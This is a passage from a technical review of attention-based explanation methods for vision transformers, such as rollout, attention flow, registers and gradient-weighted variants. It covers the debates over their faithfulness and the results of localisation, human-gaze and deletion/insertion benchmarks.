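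None of these omissions proves that attention weights fail in a given model, because the omitted parts might agree with the weights. Jain and Wallace looked for such agreement in text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional recurrent network. They compared the weights with gradients, and with the change in output when one word is left out, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is interpreted much like Spearman's. The correlation with gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey.

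When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes the words before attention is applied, so a weight on a position is no longer a weight on the word there. The same concern about mixing motivated rollout.

In another experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. They concluded that a heatmap singling out "waste" as the reason is misleading. They also found exceptions. In hospital notes that indicate diabetes, for example, a few words decide the label, and moving attention away from them changes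 the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. The trained model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas the search set the weights independently of those parameters. It could also set new weights for each passage separately. Since an average film review has 179 words, it would be surprising if the search found no alternatives. In their view, the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

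Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. One froze the attention at equal weights for all words. On news articles, the F1 score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. The model didn't need learned attention there, so attention could hardly explain its predictions. Another test trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, the second model scored 0.906 with clearly different attention. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights had therefore captured real information about which words are useful.

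The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warned against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision, and defended it mainly as a plausible one. To be faithful, a weight must match the word's effect on the model's own output, and a weight can be useful to another classifier without doing so. The undisputed finding that matters most for image heatmaps is that weights agreed only weakly with effects wherever the network had mixed its inputs first, since a vision transformer mixes its patches in every layer before the last. Rollout corrects for some of that mixing, but only the part reflected in the attention weights.

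### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give one attention method a firmer mathematical basis. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players by averaging what each one adds to every possible group. It is the only method that satisfies certain fairness rules, including that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero and that players who always add the same amount get the same value.

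One argument is that raw attention weights can be Shapley values only if all tokens receive equal attention. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But the weights from each token that attends to others sum to exactly 1, so adding any such token to a group raises the payoff by 1, and all such tokens would have the same Shapley value. The argument also applies to rollout.

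The 2021 construction for attention flow treats the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow through a group of them as the group's payoff. The flow algorithm runs once, on the whole network, so adding a token to a group always adds that token's own flow, regardless of which other tokens are in the group. A token's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to groups, so it equals the token's flow. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which derives a similar result for other kinds of transformer, calls the correspondence "trivial" and suggests that the 2021 construction may violate the rule of equal treatment.

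*Generalized Attention Flow* found a more serious fault in the proof, which relies on a flow that is not unique. In the boat example, at most 0.80 can flow from the CLS token if the flow may end only at the two patches. The hull can receive 0.70 of it and the water 0.10, or the hull 0.30 and the water 0.50. Both are maximum flows, but they rank the patches in opposite orders, so the hull's "Shapley value" depends on which one the algorithm finds. Abnar and Zuidema's separate maxima, 0.70 and 0.50, avoid this problem, but they add up to more than the 0.80 available, so they cannot be shares of this payoff. *Generalized Attention Flow* repairs the proof by adding a penalty that grows as the flow in any pipe nears zero or the pipe's capacity, which leaves exactly one solution.

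The repair does not answer Covert and colleagues' objection that attention flow uses a different game from the one people care about. In their game, the payoff of a group of patches is the class probability when the model is given only those patches. Attention flow never removes a patch. It treats the patches' contributions as strictly additive, so it cannot represent a hull and a mast that affect the prediction only when both are present. The fairness rules therefore apply to the flow, not the prediction. Attention flow gives a high score to a patch with a large flow and value vectors of zero, even though that patch has no effect on the class probability and would get a Shapley value of zero in Covert and colleagues' game.

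Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conceded that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they thought it reflected the model's confidence. Even that is doubtful for a classifier, because the flow does not depend on how the final layer uses the CLS token.

### When rollout would be exact

Reversing the omissions gives the conditions under which rollout would describe a model correctly. The value and output matrices of the heads would have to pass each token on unchanged, so that averaging the heads loses nothing and attention adds exactly AV to V. The model would need no feed-forward layers and no rescaling. Its final CLS vector would then be

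z_CLS = 2ᴸ Σ_j R_j x_j,

where x_j is the vector of token j at the input and R_j is its rollout score. In such a model, the scores are exactly the proportions in which the input tokens are mixed.

Even then, the rollout scores would not give the proportions in which the patches support a class. If w is the learned vector for "boat", patch j contributes 2ᴸ R_j (w · x_j) to the boat score. In the two-patch example, the hull's rollout score was 0.375 and the water's was 0.245. If w · x is 1 for the hull and 4 for the water, their contributions are in the ratio 0.375 to 0.98, so the water matters more although the hull has the higher rollout score. The map would rank the patches correctly for every image only if w · x were the same positive number for all of them, which would mean that no patch looks more like a boat than any other.

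Attention weights can predict the result of a deletion test only if they also stay the same when a patch is removed. Softmax prevents this by making the remaining weights sum to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is masked, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25. This changes the tokens passed to the next layer, which alters the weights in every later layer.

Biccari and colleagues examined a case where the weights stay fixed, so the rollout matrix is the same for every input. They also assumed that the output is a linear function of the mixed inputs plus a bounded error, and that the inputs are independent with an average of zero. Under these assumptions, they could prove only an upper limit on an input's average Shapley value in the removal game. This limit is proportional to the total of the input's column in the rollout matrix, plus an allowance for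 the error. A low total therefore limits how much an input can matter, but an input with a high total may still have no effect, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

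## Agreement with object outlines and human gaze

It can be proved mathematically that attention maps leave out information, but how much this matters on real photographs has to be tested. The test that needs the least computation compares a map with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object, which requires no further runs of the classifier. This measures how well the map locates the object. Many papers also present the result as evidence that the map explains the classifier's decision, but that claim needs separate support.

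### Scoring a map against an outline

An outline divides the pixels into object and background, while a heatmap gives each pixel a score. To compare them, researchers usually pick a threshold and count every pixel above it as "object". Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the thresholded map labels correctly. Intersection over union is the area where the map's object region and the outlined object overlap, divided by the total area covered by either.

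Suppose a boat covers 60 of 196 patches and the map marks 50, of which 40 lie on the boat. The map correctly labels those 40 patches and 126 background patches, so its accuracy is 166/196, or 85 per cent. The map and the boat share 40 patches and together cover 70, so their overlap, or intersection over union, is 40/70, or 57 per cent. A map that marked nothing would have an overlap of zero but an accuracy of 69 per cent, because most of the picture is background. Mean intersection over union usually averages the overlap for the object with the overlap for the background, which here is 126/156, or 81 per cent, giving a mean of 69 per cent.

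Average precision needs no threshold. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the map marks. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, lower the threshold step by step and compute

AP = Σ P_l (R_l − R_(l−1)),

where P_l and R_l are the precision and recall at step l. The result depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, not on how far apart their scores are.

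In 2021, Chefer and colleagues applied all three measures to ViT-Base on 4,276 ImageNet images with object outlines, covering 445 categories. They thresholded each map at its mean value. The scores are percentages, and "partial relevance propagation" stops at the last attention layer.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean intersection over union | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance method | 79.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
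| Partial relevance propagation | 76.3 | 57.9 | 84.7 |
| Rollout | 73.5 | 55.4 | 84.8 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 67.8 | 46.4 | 80.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.4 | 40.8 | 71.6 |
| Full relevance propagation | 51.1 | 32.9 | 55.7 |

Rollout beat raw attention by nine points of overlap. It trailed Chefer and colleagues' own gradient and relevance method by 6.5 points of overlap but only 1.3 points of average precision. Rollout therefore ranked the pixels nearly as well as that method, and much of its deficit in overlap probably comes from using the mean as the threshold for its maps.

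The gradient and relevance method reached 59.9 per cent overlap using only the last layer, which is also higher than rollout's score. One layer with class information thus located objects better than twelve layers multiplied together without it. The comparison included no random or centred map, so it's hard to tell how high a map could score without using the image.

### Boxes, and a blob in the middle

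Research on weakly supervised localisation supplies such a baseline. In this task, a model learns only from class labels, and researchers then turn its heatmap into a box around the object. *ViTOL* (Gupta, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2022) compared rollout with a gradient-weighted version on DeiT-B, a vision transformer with the same layout as ViT-Base. The gradient-weighted version multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score, sets negative products to zero, and then averages across heads and multiplies across layers, as rollout does.

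Their main measure, from Choe and colleagues, is the share of images in which the predicted box overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least a set amount. They average this share over minimum overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the threshold that suits each method best. On ImageNet, rollout scored 45.9 per cent and gradient-weighted rollout 62.8 per cent. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, they scored 49.8 and 70.8 per cent. With a minimum overlap of 0.7, rollout placed 23 per cent of ImageNet boxes correctly and gradient-weighted rollout 40 per cent.

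Choe and colleagues also scored a map that does not depend on the image, a round blob in the middle of every picture. It reached 48.9 per cent on ImageNet, three points more than rollout. The blob's width makes no difference, because the search for the best threshold finds the box size that fits the dataset.

The figures compared here come from two papers that describe the test set differently. Choe and colleagues report 10,000 images, while Gupta and colleagues report 50,000 but say they use the same splits. A difference of three points could easily come from such details. Even so, these figures give no sign that rollout finds objects better than a fixed blob. Gradient-weighted rollout clearly does better, and it matches the 62.4 per cent average that Choe and colleagues measured for class activation mapping, a class-specific method for convolutional networks.

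The blob does well because of how people take and collect photographs. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, found that one fixed central box had a localisation error of 46.3 per cent on ImageNet. A box around the whole picture had an error of 59.7 per cent, so it was right for about 40 per cent of images. If a correct box must overlap the object's box by at least half, as is usual, the object's box fills at least half of the picture in those images.

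*Restricting the Flow* (2020) makes the test harder by keeping only images whose boxes cover less than 33 per cent of the picture. That leaves 11,849 images, about a quarter of ImageNet's validation set. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. A random map would average less than 0.33.

The choice of threshold can even reverse a ranking. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and cut it at 0.5. They compared rollout with the gradient and relevance method of Chefer and colleagues and with their own method, which combines gradients with attention scores from all layers. On ImageNet images that the model classified correctly, they found:

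| Method | Intersection over union | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Rollout now beats the gradient and relevance method, which had beaten it in 2021. Above the threshold of 0.5, the gradient and relevance map marks a small area that lies almost entirely on the object. Its precision is therefore high but its recall is low, and the overlap score penalises it for missing the rest of the object. When Gupta and colleagues let each method use its best threshold, the gradient and relevance method led again, with 70.5 per cent against 46.5 for rollout. Both figures come from a DeiT-B that they had trained further with parts of its attention randomly suppressed.

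On PASCAL VOC, Leem and Seo measured an overlap of 0.16 for both rollout and the gradient and relevance method, and 0.53 for their own method, Attention Guided CAM. On the bird photographs, the overlaps were 0.31 for rollout, 0.20 for the gradient and relevance method and 0.58 for Attention Guided CAM. Class-specific methods therefore don't always locate objects better than rollout, at least at a fixed threshold.

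### Two classes in one picture

Leem and Seo left images with more than one class out of their PASCAL VOC scores, though class-agnostic maps have the most trouble with these images. Chefer and colleagues showed this with photographs of a dog and a cat and of an elephant and a zebra. Besides their own method, only Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps for the two animals, and they did not find its maps convincing. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the label is "tie", but the maps from the ordinary DeiT-B highlight the whole man wearing it.

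Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, measured how often this happens on 1,000 ImageNet images that contain several objects, because a few selected pictures can't show the frequency. Their model was built on DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels by having one network match another's output on different crops of the same picture. Grids of pasted photographs allow a more controlled test of the same weakness.

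DINO's attention maps are the best-known argument that attention shows which parts of an image a model uses. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) report that attention in DINO's last layer focuses on coherent objects, while models trained with labels or captions show stray bright spots. They also tested the models with LOST, an object-discovery method that groups similar patches into a box without labels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, LOST found a correct box in 61.9 per cent of images with DINO and 11.7 per cent with DeiT-III, a supervised model. LOST uses the patches' keys or values, not the CLS token's attention weights, so this result supports the visual impression only indirectly.

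A DINO heatmap that outlines the object well is weak evidence of which parts of the image a classifier trained on top of DINO uses. Brocki and colleagues froze the DINO network and trained only a final linear layer, which reached 77 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The heatmap doesn't depend on this layer. It shows where the CLS token gathered its information, but the linear layer may use only a small part of that information, possibly a part that came from the background.

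To test faithfulness, Brocki and colleagues blurred pixels in order of their map scores, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the class score. They then repeated this with the map for another object in the same picture and subtracted that area from the first. An informative map should do well on the first measure, and a class-specific map should do well on both. Their own method, CDAM, multiplies each token entering the last layer by the gradient of the class score.

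| Method | Area with the right class's map | Right class minus wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 393 | 0 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 348 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| CDAM, averaged over noisy copies | 827 | 823 |

Raw attention was still informative. An uninformative order of pixels should give an area near zero, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored −4. But raw attention gave the same map for "hot dog" as for the "burger" beside it. Lung scans showed a similar problem. Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model to separate benign from malignant nodules, and its attention fell on the nodule almost every time, whichever answer the model gave, although finding the nodule is only the first step in classifying it.

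### Bright spots in empty background

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, outperforms it on most tasks, but LOST found a correct box with DINOv2 in only 35.3 per cent of the VOC 2007 images. Darcet and colleagues traced the problem to a few patch tokens with abnormally large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens have a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.4 per cent exceed 150. These high-norm tokens appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that look like their neighbours, such as patches of sky.

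Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contain. The linear models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 41.7 per cent of the time from ordinary tokens and 22.8 per cent from high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were better for identifying types of aircraft, with 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary tokens and 87.3 per cent for the CLS token. The transformer seems to reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

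If the CLS token attends to a storage token in a patch of sky, the heatmap shows a bright spot there. The attention weight is correct, but by that layer the token at this position has little to do with the sky. Rollout may not remove the spot, because other tokens may attend to the same storage token in several layers, and multiplying the attention matrices accumulates their weights.

Leem and Seo show that maps from both rollout and the gradient and relevance method can have bright peaks on plain backgrounds. They attribute the peaks to the softmax, which enlarges the highest scores, and their own method uses a function that enlarges them less. It is unclear whether these peaks correspond to high-norm tokens.

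The remedy that Darcet and colleagues propose is to give the model somewhere else to store the information. They add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input, and discard them at the end. After training with four registers, the patch tokens no longer had abnormal norms. The effects on LOST and on the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier were as follows:

| Model | Trained with | LOST on VOC 2007, without → with registers | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers |
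|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Labels | 11.7 → 27.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | Captions | 38.8 → 37.1 | 78.2 → 78.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 35.3 → 55.4 | 84.3 → 84.8 |

Registers improved localisation by 20 points for DINOv2 and 15 for DeiT-III, while accuracy hardly changed. A model's patch features can evidently separate objects from background much better without a noticeable gain in classification accuracy. DINOv2 with registers still had a lower localisation score than the original DINO, which scored 61.9.

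OpenCLIP got slightly worse at finding objects with LOST when registers were added. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on its value vectors, which had no bright spots even without registers. A patch can thus receive heavy attention and still contribute nothing unusual, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for separator tokens in BERT.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to an already trained model at inference time, with no retraining. This sharpened LOST's intermediate maps but again did little for value vectors, which were already cleaner.

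Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. But they found high-norm tokens in small models too. OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as its "huge" version, so users of ordinary-sized transformers can't assume their models are free of them. They also found patches in DINOv2-L that attracted extreme attention even though they had ordinary norms, so checking the norms doesn't guarantee a clean attention map.

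All three papers provide only example pictures as evidence for the attention maps themselves. The measured localisation gains are for LOST. I expect attention maps to improve as well, but we don't know by how much.

### Filtered attention and human gaze

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) tests a modified rollout called RFEM against people's eye movements. RFEM multiplies the layers separately for each head, without averaging the heads first. In each head's result, it sets values that exceed the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations to one and all others to zero. It adds up the heads, weighted by their highest values. A class-specific version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by gradients before combining the layers.

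The eye-tracking data come from MexCulture, a collection of photographs of Mexican buildings. Gaze maps exist for 284 of them, from viewers asked to identify the architectural style, which is also the classifier's task. The other test used 1,000 images from SALICON, where people moved a mouse over everyday scenes in place of eye tracking. The classifier was a ViT-Base fine-tuned on each collection.

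Two of the gaze measures need explaining. For the area under the curve (AUC), the 5 per cent of pixels with the most gaze are the targets, and the score is the chance that a target has a higher value in the heatmap than another pixel, so 0.5 is chance level. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the heatmap's average value at the targets, in standard deviations above its own mean. The comparison also included SAW, which is rollout with gradient-weighted attention, and AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation. On MexCulture the results were:

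| Method | Similarity | Correlation | AUC | NSS | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.647 | 0.410 | 0.702 | 0.79 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| RFEM | 0.661 | 0.450 | 0.773 | 1.01 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.667 | 0.489 | 0.807 | 1.13 | 0.878 | 0.282 |
| SAW | 0.655 | 0.458 | 0.788 | 1.00 | 0.861 | 0.296 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.625 | 0.447 | 0.752 | 0.66 | 0.867 | 0.325 |
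| AttnLRP | 0.551 | 0.417 | 0.615 | 0.73 | 0.552 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.567 | 0.388 | 0.573 | 0.22 | 0.820 | 0.414 |

Filtering improved rollout on every measure here. The gain in AUC, from 0.70 to 0.77, is well beyond chance, since each average over the 284 images has a standard error of about 0.01. The gains in insertion and deletion are smaller, about 0.02 each. Adding gradients improved faithfulness more than filtering had, lowering the deletion area from 0.323 to 0.282. In Ayyar and colleagues' tests, thresholds of 0.5 to 1 standard deviations worked best, but these tests also used MexCulture, which may favour their method a little.

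The SALICON scores are much less distinct:

| Method | Similarity | Correlation | AUC | NSS | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.647 | 0.550 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.517 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.518 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.716 | 0.676 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.518 | 0.321 |
| SAW | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.518 | 0.323 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.518 | 0.325 |
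| AttnLRP | 0.716 | 0.673 | 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.515 | 0.312 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.673 | 0.630 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.518 | 0.324 |

All seven insertion areas lie between 0.515 and 0.518, too close together to distinguish the methods. On this collection, filtering raised rollout's correlation with the human pointing data from 0.55 to 0.60 but barely changed its insertion and deletion scores, which measure faithfulness to the model's decision.

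Ayyar and colleagues also used the area between lowest-first and highest-first deletion curves. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the two baselines scored 0.02 (random maps) and 1.26 (a blob in the centre), while RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69. AttnLRP was the most faithful method on ImageNet by this measure, but its AUC against human gaze was the second lowest on MexCulture and at chance level on SALICON.

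The gaze comparison lacks a centred blob as a baseline, and it needs one. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that people tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map that always marks the centre gets a high AUC. A "shuffled" AUC corrects for this by taking the non-target pixels from places where people looked in other images, which lowers the centre map's score to 0.5. The MexCulture and SALICON tests use the ordinary AUC, so some of rollout's 0.70 may come only from a bias toward the centre.

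Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with human perception should matter more than other criteria because people read the maps. That is reasonable if the aim is a map that people find easy to follow. But it seems to be the wrong priority for checking a classifier, because the errors most worth finding are those where the model uses something a person would not look at.

### Does overlap show what drives the decision?

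A map can easily localise objects well with little faithfulness to the classifier's decision. Most ImageNet pictures have a single object that stands out near the centre, so a map of whatever stands out will overlap that object whether or not the classifier used it. The centred blob, the extreme case, localised about as well as rollout in the box test but scored less than a sixth as much as filtered rollout in the deletion test of Ayyar and colleagues.

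Comparisons between real methods are more mixed. Leem and Seo found a larger overlap for rollout than for the gradient and relevance method (0.36 against 0.20), but a smaller area between the deletion curves (0.27 against 0.34). In the 2021 experiment, however, all six methods ranked in the same order on the deletion test as on overlap with the outlines. Localisation and faithfulness often go together, but a difference in overlap does not reliably predict a difference in faithfulness.

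Localisation tests are informative when the classifier is right and the background contains nothing that helps to identify the class. The evidence must then be on the object, so a map that highlights the background is wrong, and highlighting the object counts in a map's favour. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the evidence was on the object, since the Fisher vector model that recognised boats by the water was usually right about boats. Checking whether the background helps requires changing it and running the model again.

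A map that falls on the object is better evidence of faithfulness when an unfaithful map would be less likely to fall there. Suppose, with invented figures, that faithful maps fall on the object in 90 of 100 images, and maps that just highlight whatever stands out do so in 80. Seeing a map on the object then multiplies the odds that it is faithful by only 90/80, or 1.125. With small objects near the edge, the figures might be 85 and 30, and the odds would nearly triple. The restricted test in *Restricting the Flow* is more informative for this reason, and so are pictures with two classes.

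On this reply, precision is also a better measure than overlap, because a faithful map may cover only part of the object. In Leem and Seo's ImageNet results, the gradient and relevance method has a precision of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for rollout, and it also does better than rollout in their deletion test. The two measures do not fully agree, however, because Attention Guided CAM had the best deletion result but a precision of only 0.83.

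## Deletion and insertion tests on natural images

Deletion and insertion tests directly address whether a classifier used an object, which the object's outline can't show. Three studies from 2021, 2022 and 2026 applied such tests to attention maps. All three found that rollout is somewhat informative about what drives the output and that other methods are more informative. The 2021 and 2022 studies disagree on whether rollout is better than raw attention.

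### Masking pixels across ImageNet

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues gradually masked the pixels of ImageNet's validation images in order of each map's scores and measured ViT-Base's accuracy. The areas under the accuracy curves below are percentages.

| Method | Highest scores first (lower is better) | Lowest scores first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 37 |
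| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 33 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 19.6 | 50.5 | 31 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 22 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 7 |
| Full relevance propagation | 41.9 | 43.5 | 2 |

The experiment had no random baseline, but a difference of zero between the two areas can serve as one. A random map's scores are unrelated to importance, so both removal orders give the same area on average. By this measure, full relevance propagation was barely better than random. Raw attention was clearly informative, and rollout was better still. When the lowest scores were removed first, rollout was only about one point behind the gradient and relevance method. With 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.22 points, so chance can't explain rollout's lead over raw attention.

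Removing the lowest-scored pixels first is an insertion test run backwards, because the highest-scored pixels stay until the end. Rollout therefore beat raw attention on both deletion and insertion.

The scores above are for maps of the class that the model predicted. With maps of the true class instead, the gradient and relevance method improved slightly, to 16.0 and 55.0. Raw attention and rollout couldn't improve, because they produce the same map for every class. This is a small disadvantage on ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object.

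### Removing patches from a classifier trained to cope

Covert and colleagues tested the maps differently in 2022, using a fine-tuned copy of each classifier. They trained the copy to reproduce the original classifier's prediction for the complete image when randomly chosen patches were missing. They then removed patches by attention masking and tracked the probability the copy assigned to the true class, averaged over up to 1,000 test images.

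The tests used three image datasets: ImageNette, which contains ten ImageNet classes; MURA, which contains X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal; and Pets, which contains 37 breeds of cat and dog. The MURA results below cover only images that the model classified as abnormal.

| Method | ImageNette deletion | ImageNette insertion | MURA deletion | MURA insertion | Pets deletion | Pets insertion |
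|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.494 | 0.876 |
| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.692 | 0.845 | 0.672 | 0.837 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.551 | 0.900 | 0.466 | 0.890 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 | 0.505 | 0.946 |
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 | 0.388 | 0.945 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.848 |

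Last-layer attention beat rollout on all six measures. The deletion gaps were about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.18, much larger than the 95 per cent confidence margins of less than 0.02 either side of each attention score.

The learned Shapley values had an advantage because Covert and colleagues trained the explainer on the same fine-tuned copies, with the same masking, that they used in the test. Even so, the lead is large. After about 19 hours of training, the method takes 10.1 milliseconds per ImageNette image, compared with 10.6 for rollout.

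On ImageNette, rollout does better than random on deletion but worse than random on insertion. The random baseline may explain this. Its average of 0.951 means that the fine-tuned classifier stays almost certain until very few patches remain, so nearly all differences between methods arise when the image is almost empty. The few patches left are the lowest-scored ones in the deletion test and the highest-scored ones in the insertion test. Rollout's lowest-scored patches were less useful to the classifier than random patches, as they should be, but its highest-scored patches were also slightly less useful.

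High-norm tokens in plain background could cause this by drawing rollout's top scores to patches with no useful content. The top-scored patches may also lie close together and repeat each other, while random patches sample the whole picture. Covert and colleagues tested neither explanation. On MURA and Pets, rollout's insertion scores are also below random, but the differences could be due to chance.

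A class-agnostic map can mislead when it is used to explain a class the model did not predict. Covert and colleagues tested last-layer attention on X-rays that the model classified as normal, looking for the patches that supported "abnormal". The average probability of "abnormal" was 0.170 when patches were removed in random order and 0.210 when the most attended patches were removed first. Lower is better in this test, so attention did worse than random, probably because it highlighted the evidence for "normal".

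Covert and colleagues also measured whether the sum of the scores in a random set of patches correlates with the drop in probability when that set is removed. On ImageNette, last-layer attention scored 0.694, rollout 0.704 and the learned Shapley values 0.711, differences that are within or close to the error margins. SmoothGrad scored 0.703 even though its deletion area was about as bad as random. The measure uses sets of all sizes, and when all scores are positive, larger sets have both larger sums and larger effects. The correlation therefore seems to depend mostly on the number of patches in each set, and it is weak evidence about which attention map is better.

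### When a second object competes

*What Helps—and What Hurts* compared rollout with class-specific methods on ImageNet and on two-class images from PASCAL VOC and COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. It used ViT-Base as the classifier and set each removed patch to zero. In the table, faithfulness is the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area, and "LRP" is the paper's name for the gradient and relevance method of Chefer and colleagues.

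| Images | Method | Highest first | Lowest first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.269 |
| ImageNet | Gradient and relevance method | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.340 |
| VOC, two classes | Rollout | 0.714 | 0.862 | 0.148 |
| VOC, two classes | Gradient and relevance method | 0.520 | 0.923 | 0.403 |
| COCO, two classes | Rollout | 0.705 | 0.886 | 0.181 |
| COCO, two classes | Gradient and relevance method | 0.533 | 0.931 | 0.398 |

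The gap between the methods grows from 0.07 on ImageNet to 0.26 on VOC and 0.22 on COCO, probably because rollout divides its high scores between two objects. Suppose a dog and a cat each cover 40 of the 196 patches. Deleting patches in the order given by a map for "dog" can remove the whole dog within the first 40 patches, or 20 per cent of the image. If rollout scores the animals equally, they are removed together, and the dog is not gone until 80 patches, or 41 per cent, have been deleted. If rollout scores the cat higher, the cat is removed first, which may even raise the probability of "dog" because the softmax probabilities sum to 1.

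The lowest-first test should be affected less, since it removes background first with either map. This fits the figures on VOC, where about three quarters of the gap comes from the highest-first area.

They don't prove it, though, because VOC and COCO differ from ImageNet in more than the number of classes, and the paper has no comparison with single-class images from the same collections. Rollout also located the target poorly on VOC, with an overlap of 0.07 compared with 0.17 for the gradient and relevance method. Smaller or less central objects could partly explain that.

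BiCAM, the method the paper proposes, keeps negative as well as positive contributions. It had the highest faithfulness on all three collections (0.38, 0.46 and 0.44). The paper's stated reason for leaving out learned Shapley values is that they reach "only 0.294" on ImageNette. That number equals the insertion area minus the deletion area in Covert and colleagues' test (0.985 − 0.691). It was the best result in that test, where rollout's difference was only 0.058, so it is no reason to expect learned Shapley values to do badly in the BiCAM comparison.

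With BiCAM, too, the setting that located objects better had the lower faithfulness score. On VOC, combining the last eight layers gave an overlap of 0.37 and a faithfulness score of 0.463. Adding the first four layers blurred the object's outline and lowered the overlap to 0.28, but raised the faithfulness score to 0.475.

### Missing evidence or a damaged image?

Masking part of a photograph removes evidence, but it also produces an image unlike those in the training data. If the prediction changes because the image is unusual, a map can score well on the test even if it doesn't identify the evidence behind the original prediction.

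In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by removing 16 by 16 pixel squares from ImageNet images. With half of the squares blacked out, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, they were largely unrelated to the original class.

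For vision transformers, Jain and colleagues drop the tokens of removed patches instead of blacking the patches out. A small vision transformer treated this way kept its original prediction through many more removals, and its wrong answers were still related to the correct one.

They also checked whether dropping tokens makes tests of explanations more informative. They used LIME, which scores the importance of image regions by switching them on and off. On ResNet-50, removing the top regions of a LIME map changed the prediction about as often as removing random regions. On the transformer with dropped tokens, removing the top regions of the model's own LIME map changed the prediction fastest, while removing random regions rarely changed it.

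Jain and colleagues concluded that a vision transformer does not need retraining for these tests, because retraining with half of the patches missing hardly changed its behaviour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also states that discarding tokens causes no such bias.

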